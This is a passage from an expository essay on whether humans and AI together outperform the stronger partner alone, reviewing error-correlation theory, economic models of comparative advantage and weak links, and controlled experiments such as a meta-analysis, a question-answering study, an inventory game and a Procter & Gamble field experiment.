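There is good evidence that shared errors reduce the gain, but weaker support for the threshold. For equally accurate partners, the formula sets the threshold at a correlation of a²/(1 − a), where a is their accuracy. At 80% accuracy this is 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues restrict the formula to accuracies near chance, but illustrate it with partners who are right 75% or 80% of the time. Even near chance the threshold is doubtful, because equally accurate partners are each right in half of their disagreements, so any signal better than a coin toss should produce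 some gain. In the paper's proof sketch, the signal becomes no better than a coin toss only as the correlation approaches 1. The formula would therefore be a poor way to decide whether a person can help an AI that is right 99% of the time.

The correlation between people's errors and those of current AI systems depends a lot on the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human predictions with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was only 0.22 for the results of 43 social-science experiments, but 0.96 for questions about future events. Part of the 0.96 may come from chance that no forecaster could predict. For example, if two people both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 for the future events and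 −0.34 for the experiments, but combining its predictions with the human ones was still only slightly better than using the human ones alone.

The argument for hybrid societies doesn't settle whether people add more variety than a second AI system would. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They put 3,957 questions to 416 people and to AI models, mostly on matters that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies, Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew which partner to believe would have scored 78% to 79% with a person and a model, compared with 75% with the two models. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but on these questions people added more variety than another AI did.

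### Knowing whom to believe

Two judges who make different errors could do better together, but they need a way to tell whose answer to believe on each question. In the same study, the majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues then tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and partners, with several rules for choosing whom to believe in each. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better partner alone.

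A rule that uses only overall accuracy has no chance of a gain. If all it takes into account is that the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, the best it can do is follow the AI in every disagreement, which merely reproduces the AI's score. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove several results of this kind. They divide the cases into types and assume that, within each type, the combined error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. A joint advantage is then impossible in any of these situations:

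- the person's and the algorithm's error rates are the same for every type of case;
- one partner is at least as good as the other on every type;
- the person gives the algorithm's advice the same weight on every type.

In one of their examples, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half of the patients are of a type on which the doctors are off by 1.15 and the algorithm by 0.2. On the other half, the doctors are better (0.35 against 0.8). If the doctors put three quarters of the weight on the better partner for each type, the combined error is 0.45, lower than the algorithm's. If the differences are smaller, with the doctors off by 1 and the algorithm by 0.35 on the first type, and by 0.5 and 0.65 on the second, the averages stay the same but the same weights give 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. To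 improve on the stronger partner, the weaker one therefore needs to be clearly better on some cases, and the person making the decision has to know which ones.

Following whichever partner is more confident can go wrong, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. This is true even if both partners judge their own confidence perfectly, so that, for example, they are right in exactly 90% of the cases in which they are 90% sure. Their construction gives examples like this one, with 82 patients.

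1. Among the first 41 patients, the doctor can't tell 4 healthy ones from 36 ill ones, and so calls all 40 ill with 90% confidence.
2. The AI can't tell the same 4 healthy patients from the one remaining ill patient, and calls these 5 healthy with 80% confidence.
3. Each is certain, and right, about everyone else in this group.
4. For the other 41 patients, the doctor and the AI swap roles.

The doctor and the AI each get 77 of the 82 right. If we always follow the more confident of the two, we get only 74, because we wrongly call all 8 of those healthy patients ill. The doctor's 90% is accurate over all 40 patients, but the doctor is wrong about all 4 on whom the AI disagrees. Someone with a record of past disagreements would learn to believe the less confident partner in these cases, and would get all 82 right.

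Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning two such confidence levels into a yes or a no will, in some situations, do worse than the worse of the two partners, unless it always follows the same one. The only other exception is a rule that lets the AI decide unless the person is completely sure, as with the broken leg. In all other cases a gain may still be likely, but nobody can guarantee one from confidence alone. The pair also needs independent errors, or data on how the two behave together. Even such data isn't always enough, since Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to past answers from both partners and gained nothing on average.

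People also have trouble with advice that rests on evidence they have already seen. If a doctor and an AI both suspect a fracture because of the same shadow, the doctor may count the shadow twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for numerical estimates. An ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how much evidence the person and the AI share, always gains from combining their estimates as long as each has information the other lacks. But a person who counts shared evidence twice eventually does worse than the AI alone.

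How soon the AI alone does better than the two together depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. Amin and colleagues' formula gives the following thresholds for a person whose own evidence is as informative as what everybody knew beforehand. If the person already has 10% of the AI's evidence, the AI alone does better once it is about 5.7 times as precise as the person. At 45%, it needs to be only about 1.5 times as precise. At 75% or more, the two together don't do best at any level of AI ability. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That follows in their model, but the cause is the person's double counting, which training or a better interface might reduce.

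Seeing the AI's answer can also make people's errors more like the AI's. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, the majority was right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% when people worked unaided. They don't claim that this proves the advice caused the drop. Overall accuracy barely changed (61.7% against 62.5%), so the total alone would not have revealed the drop.

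### Where the models stop

Most of these results concern choosing between two existing answers, where the choice must be wrong if both answers are wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, points out that such a choice can never do better than picking the better answer in every case.

Numerical estimates leave a little more room for improvement because they can be averaged. Suppose a tumour measures 20 mm, the AI estimates 22 and the doctor 16. An average that gives the AI twice the doctor's weight is exactly 20. If the two judges' errors are independent and neither judge is systematically biased, the best weighted average has a smaller average squared error than the stronger judge alone, even if the weights are the same in every case. Donahue and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the combined error can't be smaller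 than both individual errors. The gain shrinks quickly as the weaker judge gets worse. The best weighted average cuts the AI's average squared error by 20% if the person's is 4 times as large, but by only about 1% if it is 100 times as large.

Averaging combines answers the partners already have. Guo and colleagues exclude conversations in which the partners come up with new answers, and say that gains beyond their limits may be possible there. The table of eight patterns has a row for cases in which both first answers are wrong and the final decision is right. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, such a case only means reversing an answer on which both agreed, but for an open-ended problem it could mean finding a proof that neither partner had. When there are more than two possible answers, both partners can be wrong even if they disagree, so the simple count of overrides no longer works.

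On a frontier task, a and h may both be 0, in which case the odds formula gives 0 divided by 0. A mathematician may still have half of an argument and an AI the other half. We can't tell from the two scores whether the halves fit together, so we would have to look at the arguments themselves.

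## Why might people add economic value beside a superior machine?

A person who can't improve an AI system's answers may still add value by taking over some of its work. The system runs on a limited number of chips, so each task a person does frees it to do something else. Economists since David Ricardo have used this reasoning to explain why two partners can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The weaker partner has a *comparative advantage* in the tasks where the other's relative lead is smallest.

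### Ten tests a day

Suppose a company makes products that each need one design and one test. An AI system can do a total of 100 designs and tests a day, in any mix. A person can do 1 design or 10 tests a day, so the AI is 100 times as fast at designing but only 10 times as fast at testing.

- Working alone, the AI does 50 designs and 50 tests and makes 50 products.
- The person alone spends most of the day designing and finishes about 0.9 of a product.
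- Working together, the person does 10 tests while the AI does 55 designs and 45 tests, which makes 55 products.

The person should test rather than design because a day of testing saves the AI ten steps, while a day of designing would save it only one.

With ten times the computing power, the AI makes 500 products alone and 505 with the person. The person still adds 5 products, but the gain falls from 10% to 1%. In general, an AI that can do Q steps a day makes Q/2 products alone and (Q + 10)/2 with the person.

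Trade therefore raises total output, but it doesn't make anything possible that wasn't already. If the AI runs around the clock, it could make the same 55 products alone by working 2.4 hours into the next day. With ten times the computing power, it would need about 14 extra minutes to match the pair's 505.

So far, the example has assumed that the person is unpaid. On the same budget, the company could use the AI alone and spend the person's wage on more computing. The person's ten tests save ten steps, so if the wage buys more than ten steps, the company makes more products without the person.

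The argument for hiring people thus depends on computing staying scarce. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used comparative advantage to answer AI developers who expect their technology to put many people out of work. Smith has since stressed that he only called it possible that people will always have plentiful, well-paid jobs, and that one reason would be a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing or a cap on the land and energy that data centres may use. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, one speaker objects that if computing is so valuable, it makes sense in the long run to build more chip factories. Smith's argument can hold only if something stops people from building them fast enough to end the scarcity.

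Handing work over also takes effort. If the AI needs two steps to prepare and check each of the person's ten tests, it spends 20 steps to save 10, and the two together make only 45 products. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem, using the example of a data scientist whose AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report, which the data scientist then checks once. Taking back the search for data would break up the AI's run of steps and add another point where a person has to act. It can be more efficient to leave that step to the AI, even if the data scientist has a comparative advantage in it.

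Demirer and colleagues also found that AI is more likely to do a step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps. This evidence is somewhat indirect because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

### When computing becomes abundant

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to a whole economy as computing grows. His two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

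Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, though people may also continue to do some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because they do it more cheaply than AI would.

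If the AI did only the designing and left all the testing to the person, as Ricardo might lead us to expect, the company could finish only 10 products a day, and the AI's other 90 designs would pile up untested. Restrepo makes the same argument about the economy in general. If AI did only some of the essential work, the fixed amount of human work would limit how much of AI's growing output could be used, and the economy would do better to shift some computing to the work people were doing.

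If all work is a bottleneck, and everyone has the same skills, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + C × H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the number of people, C is the computing needed to replace one person's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. The products example has this form, with A = ½, C = 10 and H = 1. The formula adds people's work to the computing instead of multiplying the two, so more computing doesn't make a person more productive.

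A competitive market then pays each person A × C, the value of the computing they save. In the example, that is 5 products a day. But anyone who earns exactly this much costs as much as the computing that would replace them. At a matched budget the joint advantage is therefore zero, although total output would fall if the person stayed at home. (The supplementary work left to people is an exception, since replacing them there would cost more than their wages.)

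As computing grows, people's share of income goes to zero, though on Restrepo's figures this could take a while. He puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, and his lowest figure for a person is 10¹⁵. At that rate, eight billion people would still be worth about 8,000 times as much as all the machines. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, and an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

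This argument depends heavily on the assumption that each task takes a finite and fairly stable amount of computing to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption so that physical tasks take much more computing than mathematics or logic, because moving around and handling objects can require enormous amounts of it, even though people find them effortless. People then keep some of the essential physical work for a long time, and forever if the computing required is infinite or the supply of computing stops growing.

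### Steps that only people can do

Now suppose that only the person can do the tests. The AI alone makes no products, and the two together make 10 a day. With ten times the computing power they still make 10, because the AI was already waiting for the person's tests. Testing is a *weak link*, a step whose slowness or low quality limits the output of the whole process.

The pair makes 10 products a day and the person alone makes 0.9, so the joint advantage is about 9 a day, and extra computing doesn't shrink it. If the person couldn't do the designs, neither partner could finish a product alone. That case is the clearest economic example of an outcome neither could reach without the other, though it assumes that each has an ability the other can't acquire.

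A step may be closed to AI because AI can't do it, or because a rule reserves it for people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives deciding which hypothesis to test as an example of something people must still do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to people as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked AI work can create legal liability. If the law requires an engineer to sign off every bridge, an AI system without an engineer can't deliver a bridge. But the signature may not make the bridge any better, in which case the engineer provides oversight and the advantage comes from the law. (A later section asks which human-only steps might endure.)

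Most production is less rigid than one design and one test per product. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which more of one task can partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. At σ = 0, a surplus design is worth nothing without a test. At any σ below 1, every task is still essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only finite output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

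(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so doing all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth. That last estimate depends heavily on σ. The gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5 and nearly 240% at σ = 0.75.

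Assuming that nothing else changes is a big restriction, because an AI that good at thinking might find ways to automate the rest. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

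If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. People also end up with practically all the income, because everything the machines do has become abundant. In Restrepo's model, people end up with practically none of it. Both models treat some tasks as essential to growth. They reach opposite results mainly because they differ on whether AI can do the last essential task at a finite cost.

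Neither model is evidence on that question, because each assumes the answer. The historical data in Jones and Tonetti's paper don't settle it either, and some of them are uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

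The projections also vary with the scenario and the version of the paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes the paper as projecting output only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, and objects that at least 30% is more likely because automation will come earlier. The disagreement is about how soon the weak links will disappear. A long delay would prolong the joint advantage of people and AI but not make it permanent.

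### When one mistake spoils the product

The person's tests have so far been as good as the AI's. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the result. The title refers to the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a product needs ten steps to go right, and an AI gets each step right 99% of the time. The product succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. If a person who is right 90% of the time takes over one step, the success rate falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 82%. The weaker worker lowers the quality of the whole product, even though the AI still does the other nine steps well.

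The person saves the AI some work. In the time it takes to do 1,000 steps, the AI alone can make 100 products, of which about 90 are good. If the person does one step of each product, the AI can make 111, of which about 91 are good. The company gets one more good product and ten more faulty ones, which might be acceptable if it makes T-shirts but not if it makes space shuttles.

In Kremer's model, workers who make few mistakes end up working with each other, and their output rises steeply with skill. He was writing about people, but the same reasoning suggests that companies would group their most reliable AI systems together and keep less reliable people away from them.

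The multiplication can also work in the person's favour. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time on each of nine steps but only 60% of the time on the tenth. Alone, it gets all ten right 55% of the time. If a person who is right 90% of the time takes the tenth step, the success rate rises to 82%. If the AI were right only 80% of the time on each of the first nine steps, the same person would raise the success rate from 8% to just 12%. As long as the AI stays bad at the tenth step, its progress on the others makes the person more valuable.

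*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's attention to this model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A machine can take over any task at a fixed quality. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains the model in detail.

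A worker with eight hours and four tasks might spend two hours on each. If each hour adds one point of quality to a task, and output is the product of the four qualities, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Now a machine takes over two tasks at a quality of 1.5, which is worse than the worker's 2. The worker can then spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Because of it, a worker's income can rise when a machine takes over part of the job, and counting the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it replaces.

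The model also implies that, costs aside, a worker can add value beside a better machine only if a whole day on one task gives a better result than the machine's. If the machine improves to a quality of 7 on every task, it produces 7⁴ = 2,401 alone. A worker who spends all eight hours on one task and leaves the other three to the machine raises this to 7³ × 8 = 2,744. If the machine's quality reaches 9, it produces 6,561 alone, and the worker's help would reduce that to 5,832. The model probably overstates what the worker can add, since the eighth hour on a task rarely improves it as much as the first.

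Dario Amodei has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans says this can happen if the remaining tasks are the ones that limit quality, but he warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. A reader commenting on the newsletter essay warned that office workers may become more and more valuable until, suddenly, they aren't. In the example above, the worker likewise still adds 343 at a machine quality of 7 but nothing at 8.

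A machine can be better than any one person and still have a weakness that more copies of it won't fix. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model companies that need both coding and writing. They rate a team by the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is low if either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing rates 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the scores reversed. Together they average 5 on each skill and rate 5.

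We can use their formula to rate an AI that scores 9 for coding and 3 for writing. It rates 4.5, far above either person. A thousand copies of it still rate 4.5 because they are all weak at writing, but one copy with one human writer rates about 5.5. If the AI's writing score rises to 9, it rates 9 alone, and adding the writer lowers the rating to 6.4. As with the hybrid societies, a different AI model could also have supplied the missing skill.

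### What "most valuable" could mean

People who expect joint work to produce the most value could mean the most total value, the most value per hour of human work, or the largest contribution by the person. The products example gives a different answer for each. The table assumes an eight-hour day, and "lost without the person" is what the pair makes minus what the AI makes alone.

| Situation | Total products a day | Per hour of human work | Lost without the person |
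|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do everything, 100 steps | 55 | 6.9 | 5 |
| AI can do everything, 1,000 steps | 505 | 63 | 5 |
| Only the person can test, 100 steps | 10 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Only the person can test, 1,000 steps | 10 | 1.25 | 10 |

Value per hour of human work can be misleading. It rises ninefold between the first two rows, although the person does the same ten tests and adds the same five products. Like augmentation, it can be high even if the person contributes nothing.

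A much better measure is how much would be lost without the person. This is close to the joint advantage whenever AI is the stronger partner, but we can't use it to divide the credit. If only the person can test, the pair would lose all 10 products without the person and 9 of the same 10 without the AI.

People could add as much value as they did before AI and still account for a negligible share of total output. Restrepo argues that people's total wages in his AI economy would be at least as high as before AI, because a group of workers could always separate from that economy and produce what they used to. But he also writes that "we would not be missed", since output would hardly change if half of us stopped working.

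Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about wages assumes people and AI don't compete for any other scarce resource, such as land. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* illustrates the danger of such competition with horses, which still have some work but are far fewer than before the car. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe an economy in which growth explodes while wages stagnate in the long run, so total value can increase enormously while the value one more person adds does not.

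*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* quotes a writer named Oks, who asks whether people working with AI produce less in total than AI could produce alone. The essay argues that we could answer this correctly and still not know how many jobs there will be, how well they will pay or who will own the AI. We would also learn little about discovery. In the first example, the person adds 10% to the company's output by doing tests that the AI could have done, and a laboratory could gain 10% in the same way without finding anything its AI would have missed.

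## What have controlled experiments found?

Experiments can measure what people and AI can each do, which economic models have to assume. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

### The average pair

Some of these experiments counted correct answers and others rated the quality of a piece of work. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. For the joint advantage, this gives

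g = (average of the pairs − average of the better partner) / standard deviation

with a slight correction for small samples. The mean was −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pairs would score 2.3 points lower than the better partner alone.

| Results included | Average gain (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
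| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The overall average is a poor guide to any single experiment, because only about 2% of the variation between results comes from sampling error and the rest reflects real differences between the experiments. The biggest known difference is which partner was stronger. When the AI was stronger, pairs scored 0.54 below the AI alone but 0.74 above people alone.

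The gain in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, is much less certain, because it rests on 34 results and the interval includes zero. Still, pairs did better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, where they chose from a list of options. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave each partner a separate part of the task in advance. Their average gain was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

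Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, even though both should help a person judge when to trust the AI. An explanation may be of little use to someone who never finds out whether the AI was right.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that a typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, and that participants had no practice beforehand and were not given the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with *outcome feedback*, in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

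The average gain was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36 for the difference, which means the data are 2.36 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 70% confident that feedback matters.

The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, and the Bayes factor was 21, enough to raise 50% confidence to about 95%. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Feedback and explanations plausibly work together because someone who learns that the AI was wrong can review its explanation to see what such a mistake looks like. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results,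 and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48.

None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may therefore have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors from the 2024 analysis one at a time and found that the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

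In three studies with case-by-case data, participants gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI, provided they had useful signs to go by. This learning can bring a pair's score up to the AI's, but to exceed it, people would also have to learn when not to follow the AI.

### Four more right answers out of 952

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to combine answers from people and AI without relying on people to decide which answers to believe. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long documents and detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. More than 420 online workers also took part, with at least three answering each question.

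Xu and colleagues dropped one test on which the AI scored 98%. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their rules and the other 952 to test them. A typical rule took the AI's answer unless its confidence was below some threshold, and otherwise took the majority answer of the workers. The results were:

- people alone: 49.9%
- AI alone: 68.9%
- the best rule for combining them: 69.3%

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about four questions. Even that slightly overstates the benefit, because it comes from the best of several rules.

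The possible gain was small, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Somebody who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 78%, and the best rule achieved only about a twentieth of that gain. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tests its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. A better signal would have been useful there, because people did relatively well on those tests. On one of them, people scored 83% and the AI 82%, and people tended to recognise attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI tended to recognise technical threats.

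The experimenters also gave people AI help on the 122 test questions where the AI was least sure. People scored 28.4% unaided and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with AI help beat it by less than one question. The help mainly raised scores on questions the AI already got right, by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, scores rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Rules that chose between the AI's answer and an individual worker's significantly beat both on these questions, but rules that used the workers' majority answers did not.

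In another version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This helped with some tasks, such as answering questions about long documents, but failed completely on deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been deceptive, GPT-5-mini wrote questions about gardening instead of asking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to use what they were good at.

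The study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain. Xu and colleagues estimate that it would detect a true effect that small only 5.4% of the time. It would probably have detected a gain of several points. The workers were not experts, and they scored 44% on a set of very difficult science questions. Physicists and chemists might have known more of what the AI didn't.

### A 10% gain in an inventory game

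People added much more in a classroom experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The 69 participants played a computer game, based on real sales data, in which they decided how many units of three products to order in each period. Ordering too few lost sales, and ordering too many added storage costs. Deliveries could take longer than promised, and some orders for one product never arrived.

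A standard formula from operations research, the mathematics of running a business, recommended an order each time. The "AI" was a language model that saw this recommendation and could overrule it. Each participant played one product in each of three ways: with only the formula's advice, with the AI's advice and reasons, and as an adviser who could send the AI instructions every four periods. The scores below are profits as a share of an almost unattainable maximum, the profit if the shop met all demand and never had anything left over.

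| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| AI alone (with the formula) | 0.482 |
| AI, with instructions from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the AI | 0.534 |

People with the AI's advice made about 10% more than people without the AI or the AI alone, whichever made more. A gain that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). The people without the AI had help from the formula, which if anything makes the comparison stricter.

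Participants changed the AI's orders most after sudden jumps in demand. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. For the product with missing deliveries, the AI sometimes kept counting lost orders as still on the way, and people ordered more to make up for them.

None of this required knowledge the AI couldn't have had. Baek and colleagues point out that the language model improved on the formula by the same sort of reasoning, and that people and the model missed different things. A second language model might therefore have caught some of the same mistakes, and so might a line of code that wrote off overdue orders. The game's automated arms included neither, so the experiment shows that people improved on this AI system, but not that they were the only or cheapest way to improve it.

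People working with AI could do better on average than either people or AI alone, even if nobody beat both their own solo score and the AI's. This would happen if weak players followed the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the joint scores with what people would have earned if each had received the higher of their own solo score and the AI's average. The gains over this tougher standard were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 for the three products, and only the first was clearly above zero. Their mean is 0.019, compared with an overall gain of 0.050. More than half of the 10% gain could thus have come from weak players following the AI and strong players relying on themselves.

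The experimenters also calculated the smallest share of participants who must have beaten both their own solo score and the AI's. Nobody played the same product both alone and with the AI, so they compared groups. Suppose 80% of people would score at most 0.5 by taking the better of the two solo results, but only 20% score that low when they work with the AI. Then at least 60% must have beaten both solo results. In the experiment, the minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. But the AI's results vary from game to game, and the calculation uses its average. Someone who copied all of the AI's orders would beat that average about half of the time by luck, so part of the 30% to 60% may not reflect anything people added.

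### Why one found a gain and the other did not

The most obvious difference is how far ahead of people the AI was. GPT-5-mini led the online workers by 19 points, while the AI in the inventory game was only slightly better than people with the formula (0.482 against 0.466). We would expect a human-AI pair to do better in the inventory game, based on the 2024 analysis.

Participants in the game also got feedback, because they saw what sold and what arrived, and a mistaken order soon led to empty shelves or unsold stock. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the questions were independent, so answering one gave a worker little help with the next. Small improvements also mattered more in the game, because an order slightly closer to demand earned slightly more money, whereas someone who gets slightly closer to the right answer on a multiple-choice question still gets it wrong.

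Finally, one study combined the answers with a fixed rule, while in the other a person read the AI's reasons and then made the decision. This may have helped, but it matters what the person gets to decide. When participants only gave the AI instructions, once every four periods and often too late to correct an order, the result was 0.464, slightly below what the AI achieved without instructions.

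Because the two studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Neither comparison matched budgets either, since the AI-alone arm didn't get extra computing worth as much as the people's time.

### When the AI never works alone

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, shows what we can learn from an experiment that doesn't test AI alone. In 2024, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues had 791 employees spend a day on real problems from their own business units, such as coming up with a new product or better packaging. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with a colleague from another department, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the last round). Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing how each was produced.

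| Who wrote the proposal | Quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Share among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

This is strong evidence of augmentation for people who work alone, since one employee with AI did about as well as two without it. The evidence for teams is weaker because the difference between two people with AI and two without could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

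But these figures don't show whether the employees improved on what GPT-4 would have proposed alone. Many of them kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences, while some kept none. The first group might have added nothing, or they might have asked questions that only someone with years of experience in baby care would think of. The experimenters could easily have checked by giving GPT-4 the same problems and mixing its proposals in with the others for the judges to rate.

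In this experiment, adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02, but it nearly doubled the share of proposals in the top 10%, from 7.7% to 15.0%. The increase in top proposals narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the experimenters decided to look at top proposals after planning the main analysis. If the increase is real, people may contribute more to the best ideas than to the average one, which would matter a lot for frontier tasks.

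The experiment also found that teams with AI were worse at picking their best idea, which is a warning for anyone who expects AI to produce ideas and people to choose among them. Everyone first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Teams without AI chose their best idea about half of the time, compared with about 37% for teams with AI and 20% for a random choice. The AI users still produced better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

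### The same pairs, with a different baseline

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, have scores for AI alone, but their headline result doesn't use them. They report that AI raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They call this gain "synergy", but it is augmentation because it is measured against people alone.

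Riedl and Weidmann use data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which people answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. They put accuracy at 55.5% for people alone, 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. They find that people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which would be a joint advantage even though the AI was clearly stronger than the people.

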